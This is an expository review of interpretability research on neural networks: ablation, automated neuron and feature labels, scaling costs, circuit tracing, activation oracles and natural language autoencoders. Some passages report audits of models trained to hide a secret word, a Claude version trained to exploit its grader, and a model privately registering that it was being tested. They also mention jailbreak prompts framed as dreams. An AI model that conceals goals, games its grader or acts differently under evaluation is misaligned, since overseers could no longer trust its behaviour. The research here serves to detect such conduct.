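*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* responds to earlier work that found removing highly selective units does no more harm to a network than removing others, and concluded that studying them could be misleading. It confirms the finding for overall accuracy but rejects the conclusion, because removing these units reduces accuracy on individual classes. Removing channels that better matched an annotated concept also tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class, though this relation was weaker than the one between damage and selectivity for a single class.

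Freiesleben still finds the effects on single classes relatively small, at about 8% on average with one extreme case of 50%. Expecting larger effects from one channel among 256 seems demanding, especially since several channels often detect the same object.

Bau and colleagues removed whole sets of channels chosen by label, as a test of his "airplane" prediction would require, but in an image generator that turns random numbers into pictures of churches and their surroundings. They ranked the 512 channels of one layer by their IoU with trees in the finished pictures and removed the top 20. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while buildings and other objects stayed the same. Where a tree had hidden part of a church, the generator filled in walls and windows. Setting 20 "door" channels to a high activation added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited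 each building, but almost never put a door in a tree or in the sky.

This is strong evidence that the labels accurately describe something about what the channels do, because the labels came first and the predictions were specific. It also shows that a concept can be spread across many channels, since removing the 20 best-matching channels left nearly half of the tree area. It doesn't settle Freiesleben's prediction about a classifier, where a channel's label describes the input image but its effect is on the output class.

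That difference may also explain part of the contrast with GPT-2 XL. In the generator, a channel's activation comes before the picture, so a label based on the finished picture already describes the channel's output. GPT-4's labels were based only on the text that made a neuron fire. The tests also differ, because removing a unit only has to make performance worse, while an interchange intervention has to produce one particular new answer.

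### Describing what a unit promotes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, applied the same idea to language models. They describe a unit by both the text that activates it and the tokens it makes more likely. One of their examples is a feature that fires on text about business competition and bidding, and promotes the word "war". Both facts are needed to see that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "bidding war", "trade war" and "culture war".

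They propose two ways to find out what a unit promotes. VocabProj takes the direction v that the unit writes to the residual stream and computes

w = W × LayerNorm(v),

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output and W is the matrix that turns the final activations into a logit for every token. The tokens with the highest values in w are the ones the unit promotes most directly, and those with the lowest values are the ones it suppresses. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random texts, forces the unit to a high value and measures the average change in each token's logit, so it includes effects that pass through later layers. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

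Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an input test and an output test to compare these with ordinary descriptions. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the unit more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplify the unit while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two random units. A judge model then reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts came from amplifying the described unit, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. *SAEExplainer*, a more recent system for describing features, scores its descriptions with a similar pair of tests.

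The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, for residual stream features in Gemma 2 2B and MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Basis of the description | Gemma features, input | Gemma features, output | Llama neurons, input | Llama neurons, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activating text | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| The same, with the best of many candidates (Transluce) | – | – | 89.8 | 39.0 |
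| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| One description from all three kinds of evidence | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| Three separate descriptions joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

For the Gemma features, a single description written from all three kinds of evidence clearly beat every separate method on both tests, by about 8 to 10 points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same advantage for most of the other features they tested, though the margin was not always clear.

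The Llama neurons are an exception. Transluce's descriptions did best on the input test, as expected, because Choi and colleagues had selected them for predicting activations. VocabProj did best on the output test, although its lead over the joined descriptions is within the margin of error. Descriptions based on activating text scored only 36.9% and 39.0% on the output test, where guessing gives 33.3%. These descriptions are among the best available for predicting when a neuron fires, but they give almost no information about how it affects the model's text. This agrees with the audit of GPT-2 XL, which used an older model and a different test.

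The input test is lenient because any difference in the right direction passes. Descriptions that are too narrow can also pass, just as they can score well on precision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy and note that both output methods can describe only what can be expressed in the model's vocabulary. For instance, a unit that tracks a token's position in a sentence might not promote any meaningful set of words.

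Knowing how a feature affects a model's output can also help researchers find inputs that activate it but are missing from their dataset. Some features never fire on the texts researchers have collected, and Neuronpedia lists them as dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens these features promote or suppress, often using just a start marker and a single token. The prompts activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they tried and 9% of the MLP ones.

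### When input and output disagree

A unit's input and output sides differ more often in some layers than in others. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the model's input, from output features, which change its output. They used VocabProj to list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are on this list, and its output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens.

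Few features in Gemma 2 had both high input scores and high output scores. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third, while features in between scored low on both. A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" shows why an accurate input label can mislead. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word were "primary". The label correctly names what the feature represents, but later layers determine how it affects the output.

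This matters to anyone who uses labels to choose features for steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on a steering benchmark after dropping features with low output scores. Much of that improvement is measured against another team's earlier published results. With Arad and colleagues' own features, using the strictest filter instead of none raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another.

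Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that describes a feature's input side, its output side and the connection between them, then tests and revises all three descriptions. Among 215 features in Gemma 2 2B whose input and output descriptions passed, 70.7% had different meanings on the two sides. One feature fires on text about tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". Another fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", and the researchers could find no connection. Such cases made up only 7% of the total. In most of the others the two meanings were related, as with tourism, and some were very close, such as legal citations and the word "statutes". The 70.7% figure therefore depends on counting even closely related meanings as different. In a smaller sample, Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged the two descriptions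 similar for 41% of features.

The agent's output descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. Part of this gain is automatic, because the agent revises its descriptions against the same score used in the comparison. The agent also used about 150 times as many tokens per feature.

A description of a feature's effect on output also depends on how strongly researchers steer the feature. Qwen3-1.7B normally includes a disclaimer about being an AI in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity, and one of its features is labelled "AI self-disclaimer". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that amplifying this feature strongly enough made the disclaimers disappear. At an intermediate strength, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Steering a similar feature in Gemma switched the model's voice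 more cleanly, to a collective "we". A search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent switches, but the model's text had already deteriorated at the strengths where its style changed, so the search couldn't show how common such switches are.

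## How does each approach scale to very large models?

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion, while the largest publicly downloadable models now have about a trillion. The work needed for network dissection grows mainly with the number of subjects a network deals with, the work for neuron descriptions with the number of units, and the work for hand-tracing with the number of behaviours.

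Dissection runs the network once over a fixed set of images and records every unit during that run. Comparing units with concepts is then routine computation that can be split across many machines. At two minutes per unit, the fast beam search for formulas takes about 17 hours for the 512 channels in ResNet-18's last convolutional layer. At the same rate, one machine would take about 14 months to search as many units as GPT-2 XL has neurons.

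Annotation is harder to scale because every new domain needs its own annotations. Segmentation models can do much of the annotation for images. For text, Mu and Andreas could mark words and parts of speech automatically, but a person or a language model has to judge whether a passage is sarcastic or concerns legal liability.

### Counting the neurons

A model's architecture determines how many MLP neurons it has. Each cost in the table is that number multiplied by the 4.6 cents per neuron that Transluce paid in 2024.

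| Model | MLP neurons | Cost at 4.6 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 × 6,400 = 307,200 | $14,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 | $21,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 × 28,672 = 2,293,760 | $106,000 |
| Kimi K2 (2025, a trillion parameters) | 60 × 385 × 2,048 + 18,432 = 47,327,232 | $2.2 million |

The number of neurons grows only fivefold from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion-parameter one, because each neuron in the larger model also has more weights. Kimi K2 does not follow this pattern. In 60 of its 61 layers it has 385 small MLP blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only nine of them. Most of its neurons therefore process only a small share of the text, and finding examples for them takes longer. The estimates also leave out the higher cost of running a larger model. Even so, a large company could afford to describe every neuron in a trillion-parameter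 model.

### Labelling millions of features

Learned features can be far more numerous than neurons, so Paulo and colleagues looked for cheaper ways to write and score labels. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 short excerpts per feature and estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200. That estimate looks low, because the excerpts alone come to 1,280 tokens per feature, which would cost about $440 per million features at the price their scoring figures imply. Either amount is still small compared with the cost of checking the labels.

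The two main scores are fuzzing (the test with marked tokens) and detection, in which a language model reads a label and several texts and judges which texts activate the feature. The table gives the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
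| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole text at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs probabilities that the providers of closed models don't release. At these prices, labelling the 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replacement model would cost about $6,000, and scoring the labels by fuzzing would cost about $200,000.

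Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and don't seem to be worse at scoring labels. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. But fuzzing and detection miss different mistakes. One feature's label, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5. The label matches the right kind of word, but it doesn't help pick out the texts in which the feature fires, because almost any text contains such verbs.

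Features scored much higher than neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median detection score was 0.83 for features of the residual stream and 0.53 for neurons, even though Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token. Choi and colleagues had described the same model's neurons with some success. The two studies' neuron results probably differ largely because Paulo and colleagues drew test texts from the whole activation range, while Choi and colleagues drew them mostly from its extremes.

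Larger sets of features got better scores. In Gemma 2 9B, the median detection score was 0.70 with 16,000 features per layer and 0.74 with 131,000. But the larger set contains rarer features. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 30% of the larger set's features fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired, while about 10% of the smaller set's fired fewer than 200 times. Labels for a large set also have to be more precise, because it contains many similar features. Scoring labels on random texts seldom tests whether they distinguish a feature from the features most like it.

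### Do labels get worse as models grow?

In 2023, Bills and colleagues found that neuron labels scored much worse on larger subject models. Later work hasn't settled whether this still holds. Paulo and colleagues studied models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show a trend. They found that the explainer is no longer the main limit. Labels by Llama 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person had median detection scores of 0.74 or 0.75, and only the much smaller Llama 8B did worse, at 0.70.

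Labelling features by the inputs that activate them is likely to get harder as models become more capable, because an explainer has to approximate everything the model computes before the feature. The feature's effect on the output may stay simple. For example, one Gemma feature makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Labels for larger models may therefore have to rely more on what features do to the output.

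In image classifiers, size alone doesn't seem to help much, since the gains that Zhou and colleagues got from widening AlexNet soon levelled off.

### Tracing a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested hand-tracing on Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, which has 5,120 attention heads compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. The paper studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. The 7-billion-parameter version picks the right letter only 26% of the time, about chance, while the large version gets 68%, so the behaviour couldn't have been studied in the smaller model.

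Finding the last steps of the circuit was straightforward. Every head and MLP block adds its output f to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to the logits is

(1/r) × W f,

where W is the matrix that turns the final activations into logits and r is the factor by which the model rescales them. One run per prompt gives this number for every component. Of about 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. When the researchers patched these 45 with activations from a question that had a different answer, the model mostly switched to that question's letter.

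In Chinchilla, "correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right multiple-choice answer and copy it to the output. Researchers proposed that these heads find the letter by its place in the list, as the "Nth item". They compressed the heads' queries and keys from 128 dimensions to three without losing performance, then tested the same three dimensions on altered prompts. Changing the punctuation made no difference. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads contributed almost nothing. The "Nth item" explanation is therefore partly right, but the heads also depend on the particular letters A to D.

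The study did not establish why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, though later layers may have compensated. It also covers mainly the end of the circuit and treats each MLP block as a single part. Locating components scaled well because it is almost entirely automated, but working out what they represent did not, because it relied on manual work that Lieberum and colleagues call very labour-intensive.

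### The size of a replacement model

Learned features make the parts of a circuit easier to name, but researchers have to train them first. For a cross-layer transcoder, the number of weights to train rises steeply with depth, because each feature needs one weight vector for reading and another for each layer it can write to. In a model with L layers, each feature needs an average of 1 + (L + 1)/2 vectors.

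Suppose a team builds one for a model with the shape of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in its residual stream, and uses 30 million features, as Anthropic did for Haiku. It needs

30 million × 17.5 × 4,096 ≈ 2.2 trillion weights,

or more than 250 times as many as the model it explains. Ordinary transcoders, which write to one layer each, would need about 250 billion for the same number of features. Either can use fewer features, at the price of larger errors.

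### Training a model that is easier to trace

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the method for interpreting it. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and less opportunity to mix unrelated concepts.

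They tested these models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

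The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal, and an unmatched bracket in a comment should inflate it. Both changes caused errors in the model. The long list also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which nobody has traced, and this is strong evidence that the circuit isn't merely a product of sparse training.

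A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an equally capable dense model. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser makes the model less capable. Increasing the total size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match frontier systems. People still had to do the final interpretation, which took about a day per circuit for three circuits chosen because they looked simple.

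Two developments may make the sparse-model method more useful. In one, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks translating activations in both directions. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model changed the dense model's answer as expected, although the effect was weaker on a second task. In the other, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and explains a substantial share of the nonzero ones, but could not do the same for dense models.

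### Asking questions about activations

Other researchers train a language model to describe whole activation vectors in words, instead of labelling individual units. The compute needed for training depends on the size of the model, and the compute needed to run it depends on how many activations someone wants to read.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about the original's activations. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the program adds an activation vector v to the copy's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

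h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The copy learned from about a million examples, which included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B, far less compute than describing every neuron would take.

The main tests used models that others had trained to keep a secret. In one, a model gives hints about a word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that also used the model's internals. On a test with encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. It matched or beat the best method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks.

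An oracle might succeed merely by reconstructing the input text from the activations and reasoning about that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this concern and designed a test for it, using 8-billion-parameter models. In the test, a model is taught invented facts about invented people, then given only a person's name. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The oracle had never learned these facts, so a correct answer is good evidence that it read them from the activations. It answered about 14% of questions correctly on the open models, compared with 5% without oracle training, and 35% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracle missed most of what they had learned.

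Oracles also guess, and they are frequently wrong. Because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, they give wrong answers as readily as right ones. If an oracle doesn't report a concept, that doesn't show the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Answers that pass through labelled concepts

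One way to check an oracle's answer is to restrict its input. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) does this with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reduces the activations at each token to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts, and the decoder receives only those concepts and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. The researchers trained both parts to predict the text that follows, then labelled every concept with Transluce's neuron-description method. A reader can look up which labelled concepts were available to the decoder.

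The decoder was tested only on Llama 3.1 8B. One test used prompts that trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, for instance by presenting them as part of a dream. On the dream prompts, the decoder identified the harmful request half the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. On another kind of trick, the restriction to 16 concepts left out too much information, and removing it more than tripled the success rate. More training data helped at first, but the quality of the concepts levelled off at around 100 million tokens.

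The labels are sometimes only a weak check on the decoder's answers. When asked why Llama refuses harmful requests, the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a label that mentions legal contexts. But the same label also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have activated on the full stop at the end of a request such as "Give me instructions to build a bomb."

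Another case is more convincing. When asked about Llama's mistaken claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the decoder mentioned dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this mistake.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs questions and answers for training, and a user has to know what to ask. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic avoided both requirements. They trained two copies of a model together. The verbaliser turns an activation vector h into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards a small distance between h and ĥ. The team measured success by the share of variance explained,

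1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This reward does not require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to 0.6 to 0.8.

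The method works on some of the largest models in use. The team applied it to Claude Opus 4.6. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that Anthropic has also used it in audits of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of these models.

In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The texts also mention that a conversation looks like a test when the model hasn't written this itself. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the texts mentioned this in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model's own text never did. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions, where both flagged conversations were about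 designing evaluations.

The team also edited the texts to steer the model. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose second line would normally end in "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the text to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some lines made little sense.

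In a harder test, AI agents had to find out why a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Some agents found the cause without access to the training data when they used the autoencoder, but sparse autoencoders didn't help. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the odd model, so its texts may draw on its own memory as well as on the activation. The invented-people test rules this out for oracles, because they start from a copy that never learned the facts.

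### What the texts get wrong and what they cost

The texts contain many false statements. For example, one statement about an activation from a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers could check only claims about the input text, and nobody can directly check a claim about what the model was planning or suspected.

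Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal itself is at fault. A text can contain enough information to identify the right activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. For example, a text that names the wrong chronicle still points to Korean history. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result by Chalnev that fits this view. Texts from a similar system identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear classifiers were better at sorting the same activations into categories.

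Anthropic's team found that paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, so the reconstructor relies on their meaning and not on a hidden code. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify single claims. In the subtitle of its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic promises to turn "Claude's thoughts into text", which is more than these tests establish.

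Bazzani and Mossing found direct evidence that better reconstruction can come with less useful text. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks with known answers. Every score rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the texts' scores fell for naming the method behind a mathematical answer or the period in which a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims made the texts more accurate when it was limited to a short final phase, but made them vague when it was done throughout training.

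The other obstacle is the amount of compute and text required. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training phase took 36 hours on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, more than six times what the oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B needed. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything longer impractical to read in full.

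One can average activations over a stretch of tokens and describe the average, but Bazzani and Mossing found that the best length for the stretch depends on what one is looking for. A secret word appeared mostly in descriptions of a single position, and averaging diluted it. Signs that the model had made up a fact were spread over the whole invented passage, and averaging made them easier to find.

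The method can also describe the difference between two models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of versions trained to hide a word, and recovered the word for most of these versions.

The method seems much less able to show what caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen misleading hints and tested whether the method's texts revealed that a hint had changed the model's answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method raised the score on this test. They also cite an experiment in which several methods that read activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

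## Can circuits be traced and labelled automatically?

Circuit tracing gives better evidence about what caused an answer, but people have had to label and group the units by hand. Systems published since late 2025 automate most of this work.

### Tracing through neurons

The original Dallas analysis needed a specially trained replacement model and left error nodes unexplained. Arora and colleagues avoided both problems by tracing circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the output by multiplying its activation by a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the activation.

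An ordinary gradient can be misleading because, in a non-linear network, it may differ from one activation to another. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several intermediate activations. Arora and colleagues used ten, which takes ten backward passes through the network, and the result can still be noisy. They got better results with RelP, which treats each non-linear step as multiplication by the factor it applied on the given prompt. RelP also holds the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. With both fixed, a single backward pass is enough.

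Multiplying the input by the gradient overcounts contributions in Llama's MLP blocks, where each activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input x. If the two numbers are 3x and 2x, the activation is 6x². At x = 1, the activation is 6 and the gradient is 12. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives 12, twice the activation, because x counts once through each factor. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at every such product, so the contributions add up to the right total.

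Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement, using pairs such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs. They then left the top neurons in the original model unchanged, set the others to their average activations, and measured how well the model still chose between the two verbs on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

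Circuits made from the outputs of the MLP blocks needed about 100 times as many units as circuits made from neurons. If a single neuron carries the information that the subject is plural, the down-projection matrix W₂ spreads that neuron's activation over all 4,096 coordinates of the block's output. A circuit made of output coordinates may then need thousands of units to carry the same information. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is because neurons form a privileged basis and the output coordinates don't. Their measurements fit this account. A few neurons have very high contribution scores, and the top neurons are spread over many layers, whereas the top output coordinates are nearly all in the last two layers.

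In two Gemma 2 models, circuits built from neurons were again far smaller than those built from MLP outputs and close in size to those built from autoencoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski are more cautious and describe neuron circuits as matching learned-feature circuits "in some settings". Their caution seems right, since the main evidence comes from short sentences built on four patterns.

Preserving the behaviour takes many more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve over 80% of the behaviour. A person could read 200 neuron labels in an afternoon, but not that many connections.

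### From 257 neurons to 23

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas analysis on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their program added up the logits of the five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total. They excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were always active and carried no task-specific information. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained, all of which Transluce had already described automatically. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

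Lindsey and colleagues had found the same categories in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues call the match striking because the model and the units are both different. But they knew which categories to look for, and they left the other 234 neurons unexplained.

Steering gives better evidence. When the researchers changed the activations of one group at a time, five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way the label implies. Suppressing "Texas", for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. The "state" group had no effect on the top answer. The researchers chose a separate steering strength for each group, from −4 to 4 times the normal activation, so they had some freedom to find a setting that worked.

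Scaling a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of 50 similar questions. The neuron's automatic description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that changed an answer as predicted.

The automatic descriptions were much less useful for one of the grammar circuits. The neuron that contributed most at the subject noun has two descriptions, one for each direction of its activation. One mentions the token "podem", Portuguese for "they can", and the other mentions direct references to objects or concepts. When the researchers read the neuron's strongest examples, they concluded that it fires negatively on plural subjects in English. They found that another neuron fires on plural nouns in several languages, but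 its description begins "words indicating qualities or categories". A reader with only the descriptions would probably not have guessed that either neuron tracks whether the subject is plural.

### How ADAG groups and labels neurons

Transluce's descriptions cover what a neuron responds to in any text, but labelling a circuit requires knowing the neuron's role in one task. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, describes a system that derives labels from the circuit itself. The system takes a set of related prompts and works in five steps.

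1. It traces a circuit of neurons for each prompt with RelP.
2. It computes an *attribution profile* for each neuron on each prompt. One half of the profile lists how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The other half lists how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each likely next token.
3. It compares the profiles of every pair of neurons and groups similar neurons into supernodes.
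4. It writes several candidate descriptions of each supernode's inputs and several of its outputs. A simulator predicts the profile from each candidate, and ADAG keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real profile.
5. Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the two winning descriptions into a short label.

To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input profiles, a, and of their output profiles, b. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean,

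2ab / (a + b),

then averages the result over all prompts on which both neurons appear. If either similarity is zero, so is the harmonic mean. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, so that a is 0.9 and b is −0.8. Their harmonic mean is 0, and ADAG will tend to keep them apart. This matters because steering a group that contained both would partly cancel out.

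When the method sorted neurons into 64 groups on the questions about state capitals, almost no pair in the same group had completely opposite effects on the answers, compared with 10 to 23% of pairs for three standard clustering methods. But the groups aren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group, was only 0.19.

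ADAG's input profiles cover the whole prompt because the text near a neuron's activation often doesn't explain it. Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama and traced their strongest activations back to earlier tokens. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's firing only in the first three layers, and they accounted for less and less in later layers. A neuron's effects can also be distant, since more than half of the time the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one the model predicted from.

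These figures leave out the marker at the start of every text. In later layers, most of the attribution goes to that marker, probably because attention heads use it as a default target. For neurons in those layers, the profiles therefore explain only the part of the activation that comes from actual words.

### Do the machine's labels match an expert's?

To test the descriptions separately from the grouping, Arora and colleagues used eight supernodes that people had already put together for the Dallas question. One expert saw the same information as the machine explainer and wrote one description of each supernode's inputs and another of its outputs. The simulator then scored both sets of descriptions.

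| Supernode | Inputs, expert | Inputs, machine | Outputs, expert | Outputs, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

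For inputs, the expert averaged 0.779 and the machine 0.774, and each scored higher on four supernodes. The expert did better on all three "say" supernodes, whose inputs are harder to describe because the units respond to signs that a particular word is coming next. For outputs, the machine averaged 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The machine scored higher on seven supernodes and tied on the eighth.

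The comparison favours the machine in several ways. The machine's score is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same simulator that gave the final score. Arora and colleagues found that going from 5 to 20 attempts raised the machine's input scores substantially, so some of its success comes from selection. The explainer and the simulator also worked with the same prompts, so a description could score well without applying to new ones. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and simulated the descriptions, and it may simulate more accurately from its own wording than from a person's.

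The test used one expert and eight supernodes from a single circuit, so the tie on inputs could easily have been a lead for either side. The lead on outputs is too consistent to be chance, but it might shrink if the expert could see the scores and revise, as the expert in Transluce's earlier comparison could. People had also chosen the supernodes because they made sense, so the test doesn't cover groups that ADAG forms by itself, some of which are less coherent.

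### What happens when ADAG's groups are removed

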